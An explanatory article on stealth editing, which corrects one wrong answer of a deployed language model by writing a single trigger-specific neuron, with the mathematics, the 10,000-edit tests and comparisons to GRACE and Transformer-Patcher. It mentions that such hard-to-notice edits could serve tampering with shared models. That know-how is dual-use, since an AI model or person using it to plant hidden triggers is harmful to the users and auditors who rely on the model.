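# Correcting Errors in Deployed Language Models with Stealth Edits

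## What is a stealth edit, and which errors is it meant to correct?

A stealth edit is a very small change to a language model's parameters that gives it an acceptable answer to one prompt and leaves its other answers as they were. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present the method as a way to correct errors in a model that is already in service, was expensive to train, and may have passed a certification. When someone finds that such a model answers a certain prompt wrongly, the owner wants to fix that answer soon without changing anything else.

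Owners of deployed language models have good reason to correct errors quickly. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, but the invented rule spread across Hacker News and Reddit before the company's correction reached users, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Wrong answers can also create legal liability. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars after its chatbot described a bereavement discount that did not exist. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. More recently, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds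 Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It builds an answer by selecting one of these tokens, appending it to the text and repeating the computation.

The model processes text through a stack of layers to produce the scores. Each layer represents the text read so far as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called the feature vector. The feature vector at the last token of a prompt matters most here, because all the earlier text can influence it and the first token of the answer depends on it. Putting different text before the same question changes this vector.

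Each layer takes in a feature vector, computes something to add to it and passes on the sum. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the attention component of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a perceptron block works on the feature vector by itself. In a transformer, a stealth edit changes the perceptron block, which Sutton and colleagues write as

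$$B(x) = x + W_2\big(F(x)\odot\sigma(W_1\,\eta(x))\big).$$

Here $x$ is the feature vector, with $d$ numbers in it. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are two matrices, of sizes $n \times d$ and $d \times n$, and $n$ is typically larger than $d$. $F$ is an extra multiplying factor that some designs have, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Without $F$ the block is easier to read, as a sum over $n$ neurons:

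$$B(x) = x + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sigma(\langle w_k, \eta(x)\rangle)\,u_k.$$

Neuron $k$ consists of row $w_k$ of the first matrix and column $u_k$ of the second. The block computes the dot product of $w_k$ and the normalised feature vector, which is large when the two point in similar directions. The activation function $\sigma$ then turns strongly negative values into roughly zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. The neuron multiplies $u_k$ by the result and adds it to the feature vector.

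A neuron whose dot product is far below zero adds almost nothing, whatever numbers its column holds. Stealth editing depends on this. If a neuron stays off for every prompt except one, its column can be set to produce the right answer to that prompt without affecting any other prompt.

The normalisation $\eta$ makes such a neuron feasible. Its common form, RMSNorm, divides the feature vector by its length and then stretches each coordinate by a fixed factor. Undoing the stretching gives every feature vector length 1, so it lies on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. For two points on that sphere, $\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\langle x,y\rangle$, so a higher dot product means a shorter distance. A cut-off on the dot product therefore marks out a small cap around one stored vector. Without normalisation, a very long vector pointing only roughly in the right direction could have as high a dot product as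 a near-perfect match.

The entries in these and all the model's other matrices are its weights. A large model has billions of them. Training sets their values, which don't change when the model is used.

### Why training on one example moves other answers

The obvious way to fix a model's answer is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the right answer. Fine-tuning computes a gradient, which gives every weight an adjustment that would make the right answer more likely. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), an interview with model-editing researcher Eric Mitchell, illustrates the difficulty of adjusting the weights by the right amount with the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak had become the British prime minister. If the model is adjusted too little, it gives Sunak's name only for one specific sequence of words, but if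 it is adjusted too much, it also gives his name when asked who the prime minister of India is.

The leak has a formula. Take one small training step on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and look at how the model's log-probabilities for the first token of its answer change at some other prompt $x'$. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, gives the change, apart from a small error term, as

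$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\epsilon\, A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. $G$ holds the change in scores that the training example calls for at $x$, and $A$ converts changes in scores at $x'$ into changes in log-probability. The link between the two prompts is $K$, the product of the model's gradients at $x'$ and at $x$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the similarity of the two examples in the model's gradient space. Nothing in the formula confines the change to $x$. Other prompts move to the extent that $K$ ties them to it, and that need not match what a person would regard as related.

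Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how far a single training text can spread into a model's other answers. They added a fanciful passage, in which vermilion is the colour of joy, to a model's training data. Afterwards the model gave vermilion as a colour for sand, human skin and polluted water. They repeated the experiment with 1,320 texts and three families of models, and found that the probability the model gave a text's keyword (such as vermilion) in its new context before training predicted the spread fairly well. The keyword leaked into other answers when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and mostly did not when it was higher. The pattern was visible after the model had seen a text only three times.

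This is a problem for correcting errors, because the correct answer is usually one to which the model had assigned a low probability. However, training on a text about a colour had much less effect on questions about countries or jobs, and Sun and colleagues found two training methods that cut the unintended effects by at least half while the model still learned the text. Careful fine-tuning can therefore be fairly selective, but there is no guarantee of how it will affect untested prompts.

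### What makes an edit a stealth edit

Model editing is the wider task of changing selected answers without retraining the whole model. *When control meets large language models* (2026) defines it by a prompt $x_e$, its desired answer $y_e$, and a division of all other prompts into those inside the edit's scope and those outside it. The scope typically includes prompts close in meaning to $x_e$. Researchers judge the edited model on whether it answers $x_e$ with $y_e$ (reliability), whether its answers to related prompts in scope change accordingly (generalisation), and whether its answers to prompts out of scope stay the same (locality, or specificity).

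A stealth edit narrows the scope of a correction to a single prompt, the target prompt. Sutton and colleagues intend each edit to change the output for "just a single hallucinating prompt", where a hallucination is false or nonsensical output. Rewordings of the target prompt are out of scope, so the edit works as intended when a reworded question still gets the old wrong answer, though the model's owner may want that answer corrected too.

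Sutton and colleagues (2024) set out to correct known hallucinations one at a time, so that each correction can later be removed separately, with a theoretical guarantee that the model otherwise behaves as before. Many earlier methods could change an answer but lacked such a guarantee. The one in this paper is an upper limit on the probability that a randomly drawn prompt will trigger a correction meant for another. Each edit uses one neuron, with a row that responds to the target prompt's feature vector and a column that steers the model to the new answer. The paper uses "stealth editing" for a family of methods that includes two older ones, GRACE and Transformer-Patcher, which also store corrections individually.

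"Stealth" means that a user who asks about anything other than the target prompt should notice no difference. The owner does not have to keep the correction secret, and could log and publish every edit. Edits that are hard to notice would also suit someone tampering with a model, which Sutton and colleagues treat as a security risk for models that people share and cannot audit.

### One response, one fact or a whole class of faults

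A stealth edit is meant to correct a language model in the narrowest sense, by replacing one response. In one of the paper's examples, the language model GPT-J continued the words "The language of X-Faktor was" with "created by the team of the same name". The requested correction was "Hungarian", and the edited model began its continuation with that word. The request did not cover other ways of asking about X-Faktor.

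Updating a fact is more ambitious, because other answers depend on it. If Sunak is prime minister, a question about the prime minister's children should bring up Sunak's children and not Boris Johnson's. Mitchell conceded in the Stanford HAI interview that MEND, an editing method from his own group, did not do this very well. Even methods designed to update facts can change the model's response without changing the underlying fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine locate-and-edit methods, which find the layer where a fact seems to be stored and adjust a weight matrix there. One test case changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from "French" to "English". The edited models then also tended to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

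With MEMIT, a widely used method of this type, an edited Llama 3 model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts from one standard dataset, and to 69.4% of the negated ones, where it should not have appeared. On another of the four datasets, the same model gave the new answer to fewer than one in ten negated prompts, whichever method made the edit. In a different check, an edited Qwen model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer in 93.4% of its responses but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Liu and colleagues did not test stealth edits, but their results show that a changed response is weak evidence that the model has changed the underlying fact, and a stealth edit changes only the response.

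The most ambitious aim is to remove a class of faults. In January 2026 Google withdrew its AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests, after the Guardian found that the summaries ignored a patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. "Lft reference range" still brought up a summary, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. TechCrunch tried the queries shortly afterwards and got no summaries, according to Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but objected that a differently worded question might still get a misleading answer, and that other health summaries might have the same defect. As far as anyone has reported, Google only switched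 off a feature for certain searches and edited no weights, but her objections would apply equally to a stealth edit. Answers about any blood test could leave out the patient's circumstances, so correcting the fault prompt by prompt would require finding every prompt that triggers it.

Even a good editing method cannot infer from one corrected example how widely the correction should apply, because many different edited models give the right answer to the target prompt and disagree elsewhere. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) makes this point and adds that, after years of work, generalisation in model editing "remains far from satisfactory". Stealth editing avoids the problem by limiting the correction in advance to a single prompt.

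### What the owner must already have

The first requirement for a stealth edit is access to the model's weights. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can make the edit without the original training data, but one that rents a model through an online service has to ask the supplier to make it.

Someone must also have found the error, since the method doesn't search for wrong answers. According to Mitchell, the maintainer usually decides what to update, or people sift through user reports, which for a large model could mean hundreds or thousands of updates a day. Outsiders find errors too. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about circulating claims just before it published its own articles on them, and it counted 39 major errors in the first five months. When asked again days later, some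 chatbots answered correctly, often citing the new articles, while others were still wrong. Errors that disappear once better sources are available hardly need an edit, so those that persist after a correction is published are more natural candidates.

Finally, the owner has to supply the right answer, because the editing procedure does not check the new response it is given. Sutton and colleagues' experiments counted a response as a hallucination whenever it differed from the dataset's answer, whether or not it was true. One edit made a model continue "Louane, a native" with "French" instead of "of Normandy, France". That standard is reasonable for testing whether edits take hold, but an owner needs to be stricter. Right answers can also become outdated. An edit that installed Sunak's name in early 2023 would have become an error in July 2024, when he left office, which is one reason to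 want edits that can be removed individually. People may also disagree about whether there was an error. Google told the Guardian that its clinicians had reviewed the health summaries and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate".

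## How is a single correction written into a model's weights?

The owner needs the weights, the faulty prompt and the right answer, and must choose which layer to edit. The algorithm of Sutton and colleagues then overwrites one neuron in that layer's block, replacing its row in the first matrix, $W_1$, and its column in the second, $W_2$. In models with bias terms, such as GPT-J, the edit also replaces one bias. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the edit changes 8,192 weights, about one in a million. This is called an in-place edit because the model keeps its size and structure. Restoring the old row and column undoes the edit, so the owner should save them first.

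### Reading the prompt and choosing a neuron

The algorithm runs the model on the target prompt as far as the chosen block. In a transformer, it takes the feature vector at the last token, after the attention component has added its output, and normalises it as the block would. It then undoes the stretching of the coordinates (and, in GPT-J, a fixed shift), which leaves a vector of length 1. This vector, $\tau$, represents the target prompt. Any other text gives a vector $\varphi$ of length 1 in the same way.

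Earlier text affects $\tau$, so the owner has to obtain $\tau$ from the exact input the deployed model receives. If the service puts hidden instructions before each question, the target prompt has to include them.

Next the algorithm selects a neuron to overwrite, choosing the one whose row in $W_1$ has the smallest $\ell^1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values of its weights). Such a neuron has small dot products with every feature vector, so in a model without biases its activation stays near zero and it adds little to the output. In GPT-J the neuron's bias may still produce some output, but that output hardly varies from prompt to prompt.

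This rule takes little compute, but it ignores the neuron's column in $W_2$, so a neuron with small incoming weights could still matter if its column is large. Overwriting even a minor neuron also slightly changes the model's other outputs. Sutton and colleagues note that an owner could use a different rule or check the effect on validation data. The rule also ignores the prompt, so the first edit to a given layer always overwrites the same neuron. A second edit would overwrite a different one, because the first edit leaves very large weights in that neuron's row.

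### Making the neuron respond to one prompt

The new row has to give a positive score to the target prompt and a strongly negative one to everything else. The score is

$$f(\varphi) = \alpha\big(\langle \varphi-\tau,\ \tau-c\rangle + \theta\big).$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets how far $\varphi$ may lie from $\tau$ before the score turns negative. The gain $\alpha$ multiplies the result, and $c$ is a centre point, of length at most 1, that the owner can choose. With $c=0$, and because $\tau$ has length 1, the formula reduces to

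$$f(\varphi) = \alpha\big(\langle \varphi,\tau\rangle - 1 + \theta\big),$$

where $\langle\varphi,\tau\rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Sutton and colleagues used $\theta = 0.005$ in all their experiments. They set $\Delta = 50$, so the gain $\alpha = \Delta/\theta$ was 10,000. The target prompt has a cosine of 1 with itself, so its score is $10{,}000 \times 0.005 = 50$. A prompt at cosine 0.99 scores $10{,}000 \times (0.99 - 1 + 0.005) = -50$. The score is zero at cosine 0.995, which is an angle of about 5.7 degrees, or a distance of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1.

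| Cosine with the target | Angle | Score | Share of the correction released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | +50 | all |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | +40 | 80% |
| 0.9975 | 4.1° | +25 | 50% |
| 0.995 | 5.7° | 0 | none |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | −50 | practically none |
| 0.5 | 60° | −4,950 | practically none |

The activation function leaves large positive scores almost unchanged, so a prompt inside the boundary receives the correction scaled down in proportion to its score. At a cosine of 0.9975, the neuron adds half of what it adds for the target prompt. The algorithm only makes sure that the full correction gives the new answer, so half of it might give the new answer, the old one or something else.

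In GPT-J, the formula can be written directly into the weights. The row is $\tau$ multiplied by 10,000 and adjusted for the stretching that the block applies. The bias is $-9{,}950$ plus a term that cancels the fixed shift. For the target prompt, the result is $10{,}000 - 9{,}950 = 50$.

The gain is large because activation functions such as GELU and SiLU are smooth near zero, so a slightly negative score still produces some output. With a gain of 1, the target would score 0.005, which GELU would turn into about 0.0025. An unrelated prompt at cosine 0.5 would score −0.495, which GELU would turn into about −0.15. The neuron would react about sixty times more strongly to the unrelated prompt than to the target, and in the opposite direction. With a gain of 10,000, the smooth part of the function covers only a thin band around the boundary. At cosine 0.994 the score is already −10, which SiLU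 reduces to about −0.0005.

A larger threshold widens the cap. At $\theta = 0.05$, the cap would extend to 18 degrees, and the paper's upper limit on the probability of false activation was much higher.

The centre point $c$ is useful when the owner knows of a nearby prompt whose answer must not change. Suppose that prompt has feature vector $q$, at cosine 0.996 to the target. With $c=0$, it scores +10 and receives a fifth of the correction. With $c = q/2$, it scores $10{,}000 \times (1.5 \times (0.996-1) + 0.005) = -10$, so the neuron stays off, while the target still scores 50. But moving the centre also increases the cap's radius, in this example from 5.7 to about 9.5 degrees. Most of the larger cap is on the side of the target away from $q$, where there may be other prompts.

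### A threshold for models without bias terms

Llama and Mamba models have no bias terms, so there is nowhere to put the −9,950. Without a bias, a neuron's score is a dot product, which is positive on exactly half of the sphere whatever the weights are, so the neuron cannot mark out a small cap on the whole sphere.

Feature vectors occupy only part of the sphere. Sutton and colleagues found directions $v$ for which $\langle\varphi,v\rangle$ is nearly the same for every prompt's feature vector $\varphi$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the row therefore contributes almost the same amount for every prompt, as a bias would.

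To find such a direction, they collect feature vectors from Wikipedia text and compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$, which records how the vectors vary around the mean. Among all vectors with $\langle\mu,v\rangle=1$, they want the one for which the projections vary least. The solution is

$$v = \frac{C^{-1}\mu}{\langle C^{-1}\mu,\mu\rangle}.$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which feature vectors vary a lot and more to those in which they hardly vary. If the sample doesn't span all $d$ dimensions, $C$ has no inverse, so a pseudo-inverse replaces it. The experiments used 10,000 feature vectors from different tokens of only about 20 texts to keep this step quick.

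With $c=0$, and again leaving out the stretching, the new row is $\alpha\big(\tau - (1-\theta)\,v/\langle\tau,v\rangle\big)$. The score becomes

$$\alpha\big(\langle\varphi,\tau\rangle - (1-\theta)\,r\big), \qquad r = \frac{\langle\varphi,v\rangle}{\langle\tau,v\rangle}.$$

If $r$ is exactly 1, this is the score from before. The paper treats the difference as negligible, but the high gain makes the score sensitive to it. When a prompt's projection onto $v$ is 1% smaller than the target's, its score rises by about 100, twice the target's own score. For that prompt the boundary moves from cosine 0.995 to about 0.985. When the projection is 1% larger, the prompt can't activate the neuron at all. (The paper prints this error with an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which would make it 64 times smaller in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Multiplying out the paper's own formula for the row gives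 no such factor.)

The approximation therefore makes the edge of the cap less exact, but a distant prompt is still unlikely to activate the neuron. A prompt at cosine 0.5 would do so only if its projection onto $v$ were about half of the target's. In a test on layer 17 of Llama with 10,000 new Wikipedia prompts, the projections became more even as Sutton and colleagues used more feature vectors to compute $v$. The improvement then levelled off, and some spread remained.

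Language models also develop substitutes for biases during training. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a very few activations that were far larger than the rest, by a factor of up to 100,000, and that stayed largely constant whatever the input. The models needed these activations to work properly. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, so they can't serve as the direction $v$, which has to work at the last token of any prompt.

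### Finding the correction vector

With the detector in place, the algorithm looks for a column $u$, the correction vector, that makes the model give the right answer. It starts from the neuron's old column, $u_0$, and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts $u$ by small steps to reduce a loss. Let $p$ be the target prompt and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ the tokens of the right answer. The loss is

$$\Lambda(u) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log \pi_u(r_i \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}) \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{\|u\|^2}{\|u_0\|^2}.$$

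Here $\pi_u$ is the probability that the edited model assigns to a token when $u$ is in the column. (The paper's formula uses the model's raw scores instead, but those can be negative, and the logarithm is then undefined.) The sum is small when each token of the right answer is likely, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it.

The second term penalises the length of $u$ relative to that of the old column, and the positive number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, $u$ could grow much longer than the feature vector. Later layers normalise their input, so little would then remain of what the model had computed about the prompt. Sutton and colleagues found that also putting a fixed limit on the length of $u$ sometimes helped gradient descent converge.

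Gradient descent adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $u$. It also accounts for the factor by which the neuron multiplies the column, which is about 50 for the target prompt in GPT-J. In Llama, the block's extra factor $F$, computed with a matrix that the edit leaves unchanged, also multiplies the column. If $F$ were close to zero for the target prompt at the chosen neuron, the column would have to be very long, which the penalty discourages.

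The loss includes only the target prompt, so the detector alone must keep the edit from affecting other prompts. If one of them falls inside the cap, the model adds a vector that gradient descent fitted to the target prompt.

The loss also doesn't cover any text after the right answer. Sutton and colleagues edited a Mamba model to complete "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" with "French" instead of "Armenian". The edited model then continued with "He was born in Paris, France. He speaks French", although the edit specified only the word "French". An owner who wants a particular sentence has to include the whole sentence in the right answer.

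Experiments with input vectors suggest that a single vector can encode a long answer. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers optimised one vector at the input of a frozen model until the model reproduced a given text, in some cases up to 1,568 tokens long.

Runs that started from different random values often ended at vectors that were far apart, so many different vectors can produce the same text. A correction vector enters halfway through the model and passes through fewer layers than an input vector, so it may hold less information.

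### How one change carries through a whole answer

The neuron normally responds only once. After the model chooses the first token of its answer, it appends that token to the text and computes a new feature vector at that position. The detector scores this vector too, but it usually lies well outside the cap because the text now ends in "Hungarian" rather than "was".

The correction still affects later tokens in two ways. First, the first answer token is now part of the text, and even an unedited model would tend to continue sensibly from it. Second, attention computes a key and a value for every token in each layer, and later tokens use these to bring in information from earlier ones. Models usually store the keys and values instead of recomputing them. Layers above the edited block compute theirs for the last prompt token from the corrected feature vector, so every later token can draw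 on the correction in those layers. Mamba models have no attention, but they carry a running state from token to token, which has the same effect.

Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, states that, in general, a change at one position persists if it can affect a key or value that later steps will read. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses this to make a frozen model reason in a structured way. Its method changes the stored keys and values of certain tokens once and doesn't intervene again while the model writes.

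There is also evidence that models naturally keep information about several coming tokens in one feature vector. *Future Lens* (2023) found such information when it tested whether a single vector in GPT-J could be used to predict the next token and the three after it. This makes it less surprising that one vector can set up an answer of several tokens, although the experiment only read information out of a vector and a stealth edit has to write it in.

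An edit normally affects only one prompt, but the same mechanism creates an exception. Each feature vector depends only on the text up to its own token, so a longer text that begins with the exact target prompt produces the same vector at the same place, and the neuron responds there. If someone wrote "The language of X-Faktor was a matter of dispute" and asked the edited GPT-J to continue, the neuron would respond at "was", and the correction could affect later tokens.

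### Why the middle layers suit an edit best

An edit in an early layer can't easily distinguish between prompts, because the feature vector at the last token contains little information about the earlier text. Prompts with similar endings can therefore have feature vectors that lie close together. Sutton and colleagues measured this with the intrinsic dimension, which is higher when two randomly chosen feature vectors are less likely to lie close together, and found that it was low in early layers. They also had more difficulty using gradient descent in these layers to find a vector that produced the right answer.

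By contrast, a correction in the last layer changes the scores for the next token but doesn't change any keys or values, because no attention component comes after that layer's perceptron block. The rest of the answer then depends on how the model continues from that one token.

Other late layers may share some of this weakness. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B for the first part of a text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had barely any effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the top. The second-half layers mattered a great deal for predicting the current token, and seemed mainly to refine that prediction. Feature vectors also grow longer from layer to layer, so a late layer has to add a larger vector to change their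 direction by the same amount.

Csordás and colleagues used ten maths problems for most of their measurements. They also removed what a layer normally adds, whereas a stealth edit adds a vector optimised to influence the answer. Such a vector could affect later tokens in ways that the layer's usual output does not. Their results are a reason to expect late edits to be harder, especially for long answers, but they do not prove it.

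The middle layers avoid both problems. Transformer-Patcher, an older method, typically edits the last layer. Sutton and colleagues found that edits worked best about halfway through the model, where the intrinsic dimension was also highest. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 50,000 passages from Wikipedia and found a similar peak in the middle layers of every model it tested. Some models, including Pythia and Qwen, had a second peak in late layers. That study measured intrinsic dimension differently, using each vector's nearest neighbours, so its results support the general pattern but can't be used to choose which layer to edit.

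"Halfway" is also approximate. The examples in the paper use layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3, layer 18 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 33 of 48 in Mamba, and the experiments tried only every fourth layer. The owner of a different model would benefit from estimating the intrinsic dimension of several middle layers from ordinary text, then trying the edit in the most promising ones.

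## How can thousands of corrections be held in one model?

An in-place edit overwrites one neuron, so a few edits do little harm but thousands would. Each perceptron block in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 14,336 neurons, so 10,000 in-place edits to one layer would overwrite 70% of them. For larger numbers of corrections, Sutton and colleagues insert an extra block, called a jet-pack block, and leave the existing weights unchanged.

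### One row and one column per correction

A jet-pack block holding $e$ corrections computes

$$J(x) = x + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\rho(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\|x-\mu\|}.$$

$W_1$ has $e$ rows, $b$ has $e$ entries and $W_2$ has $e$ columns. Row $i$ and entry $i$ form the detector neuron for correction $i$, and column $i$ is its correction vector $u_i$. The vector $\mu$ is the mean of many feature vectors from general text. Let $\tau_i$ be the feature vector of target prompt $i$ after $\rho$ has shifted and rescaled it. With the centre point at zero, the formula becomes a sum over corrections:

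$$J(x) = x + \sum_{i=1}^{e} \alpha\,\max\big(0,\ \langle \rho(x),\tau_i\rangle - 1 + \theta\big)\,u_i.$$

The threshold $\theta$ and the gain $\alpha$ work as they do in an in-place edit. The activation function $\sigma$ is now ReLU, which turns negative numbers into exactly zero, so a detector that stays off adds nothing. The block also has its own biases, so Llama and Mamba models no longer need a substitute for them.

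Each correction takes $2d+1$ numbers, or 8,193 in the Llama model. Ten thousand corrections would add about 82 million weights, 1% of the model's size. The block can go after an existing block or alongside it. Like an in-place edit, it works best about halfway through the model.

The owner adds a correction by appending a row, a bias and a column, and deletes it by removing them. Deletion doesn't change the other corrections, and unlike with an in-place edit, there is no old neuron to restore. The mean $\mu$ has to stay fixed because every stored row depends on it.

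### Why the block subtracts a mean

Feature vectors from different texts can share a large component, which makes unrelated prompts look alike. Suppose every feature vector is the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and an individual part, and the individual parts all have the same length and are orthogonal to $\mu$ and to one another. If $\mu$ is $k$ times as long as the individual parts, the cosine between any two feature vectors is $k^2/(k^2+1)$. For $k=3$ this is 0.9. For $k=15$ it is 0.9956, which is high enough to activate a detector with a threshold of 0.005, even though the two feature vectors have only $\mu$ in common. Subtracting $\mu$ makes the cosine zero. Real feature vectors don't fit these assumptions exactly, but removing their shared component should spread them out in the same way.

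In layer 18 of GPT-J, the intrinsic dimension was 16.7 for the jet-pack block's re-centred vectors and 13.9 for the vectors used by GRACE, an older method without re-centring. Each extra unit halves the probability that two random vectors lie close together, so close pairs were about seven times rarer after re-centring. Yet Sutton and colleagues found that the two methods had similar rates of false activation. This may be because false activations were already rare.

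The experiments used the mean of 500 feature vectors from Wikipedia because its text is varied and easy to obtain. A company whose chatbot puts the same instructions before every question might do better with a mean from its own prompts, because their feature vectors would share a further component that the Wikipedia mean would not remove.

### When two corrections set each other off

Every detector scores every prompt, including the target prompts of the other corrections. For target prompt $j$, detector $i$ gives the score

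$$\alpha\big(\langle\tau_i,\tau_j\rangle - 1 + \theta\big),$$

which is positive when $\langle\tau_i,\tau_j\rangle > 1-\theta$. With $\theta = 0.005$, the cosine between the two stored vectors has to exceed 0.995. The dot product is the same in either order, so two detectors with equal thresholds either both respond to each other's prompts or both stay off.

When they do respond, the model receives a mixture. For the prompt $j$, the block adds

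$$\alpha\theta\Big(u_j + \sum_{i\neq j} s_{ij}\,u_i\Big), \qquad s_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{1-\langle\tau_i,\tau_j\rangle}{\theta}\Big).$$

At a cosine of 0.9975, $s_{ij}$ is one half, so the model gets all of the right correction and half of the other. This may be harmless if both prompts should have the same answer. If one correction is meant to produce "Hungarian" and the other "French", the model might give either answer or something else.

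The owner can find all such pairs before deploying the block by computing one matrix product, $W_1W_1^T$, and dividing out the gain, which compares every stored vector with every other. (The paper gives the cut-off for these entries as $\theta$, but its detector formula implies $1-\theta$. With $\theta = 0.005$, the paper's cut-off would flag almost every pair of vectors less than a right angle apart.) The owner can then delete one correction from each pair or lower the thresholds. For two prompts at a cosine of 0.9975, any threshold below 0.0025 stops each detector from responding to the other's prompt.

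### The test with 10,000 corrections

To measure how much interference occurs in practice, Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 corrections into one jet-pack block in each of three models. The target prompts came from MultiCounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements for a model to complete. They used the dataset's other 10,877 prompts to test whether the block affected similar prompts, and Wikipedia text to test its effect on ordinary prose. The perplexity ratio in the table measures how much less likely the original model's text is under the edited model, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

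| Model and layer | Corrections that worked | Perplexity ratio, other factual prompts | False activations, Wikipedia | False activations, other factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 0.9983 | 1.0012 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 1 | 1.0007 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Mamba 1.4B, layer 33 | 1 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0.0006 |

A prompt counted as a false activation if it set off any of the 10,000 detectors, so Llama's rate of 0.0008 means that about nine of the 10,877 factual prompts received some part of a correction meant for another prompt.

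The success rates measure only interference between corrections and do not show how many of a model's errors an owner could correct. Sutton and colleagues included a prompt only if gradient descent had already found a correction vector that worked for it in isolation. They also excluded duplicates and single-token prompts. A success rate of 0.9983 therefore means that 17 corrections in 10,000 stopped working once all the others were in place.

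The layer also matters. In tests with 1,000 and 4,000 corrections at various depths, detectors rarely responded to each other's prompts, except in Mamba's early layers, where they did so much more often.

A new correction can clash with any of those already stored, so the chance of a clash grows roughly in proportion to their number. The chance also depends on the subject matter. Corrections to a chatbot that answers questions about a single product would probably clash more often than the same number of corrections from MultiCounterFact, whose prompts are mostly unrelated to one another.

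### GRACE: a list of keys with adjustable radii

GRACE and Transformer-Patcher, the two older methods in the stealth-editing family, handle neighbouring prompts differently. GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022), attaches a list called a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the feature vector that entered the layer when the model made an error, and the value is a vector trained to produce the right answer. For a new prompt, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the prompt's feature vector lies within that key's radius, the corresponding value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the output is unchanged. In models that write text, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

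The radii change as corrections arrive. Suppose that new entries start with a radius of 1, and a new error lies at distance 1.5 from an existing key whose radius is also 1. The two regions would overlap, so GRACE compares the answers:

- If the new error needs the same answer, GRACE adds no entry and enlarges the old radius to 2.
- If it needs a different answer, GRACE adds a new key and sets both radii to 0.75, half the distance between the keys.

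Both rules have side effects. Enlarging a region extends it in every direction, including towards prompts that need no correction. Shrinking a region can exclude prompts it used to cover. For example, a rewording at distance 0.9 from the old key would lose its correction when the radius shrinks to 0.75.

The storage saved depends on how often answers recur. For T5, a small question-answering model, 1,000 edits needed only 137 keys. But when Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected 1,392 sentences in Wikipedia-style biographies, they needed 1,341 keys, because almost every correct sentence was unique. Corrections to a chatbot's answers would often be unique too, so they would save little storage.

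In the biography test, GPT2-XL's perplexity on ordinary web text barely changed, from 15.98 to 15.84. But a classifier of US Supreme Court documents became much less accurate on older documents, falling from 99% to 81% after 381 edits. Sutton and colleagues argue that GRACE becomes less specific when related prompts make it adjust its radii, and cite its low score on the original task after 1,000 edits. The Supreme Court result supports their argument better, because T5's score on its original task was already low before any edits and fell only from 0.72 to 0.69.

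### Transformer-Patcher: a trained neuron for each wrong token

*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) freezes the original weights and adds neurons to the last perceptron block, one for each mistake. In generated text, each wrong token counts as a mistake, so an answer with five wrong tokens needs five neurons. Each wrong token needs its own neuron because a change in the last block cannot reach later tokens through attention.

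A stealth edit computes its detector directly from the target prompt's feature vector. Transformer-Patcher trains its detector and its correction vector together, by minimising

$$\ell = \ell_e + a\,\ell_a + m\,(\ell_{m1} + \ell_{m2}).$$

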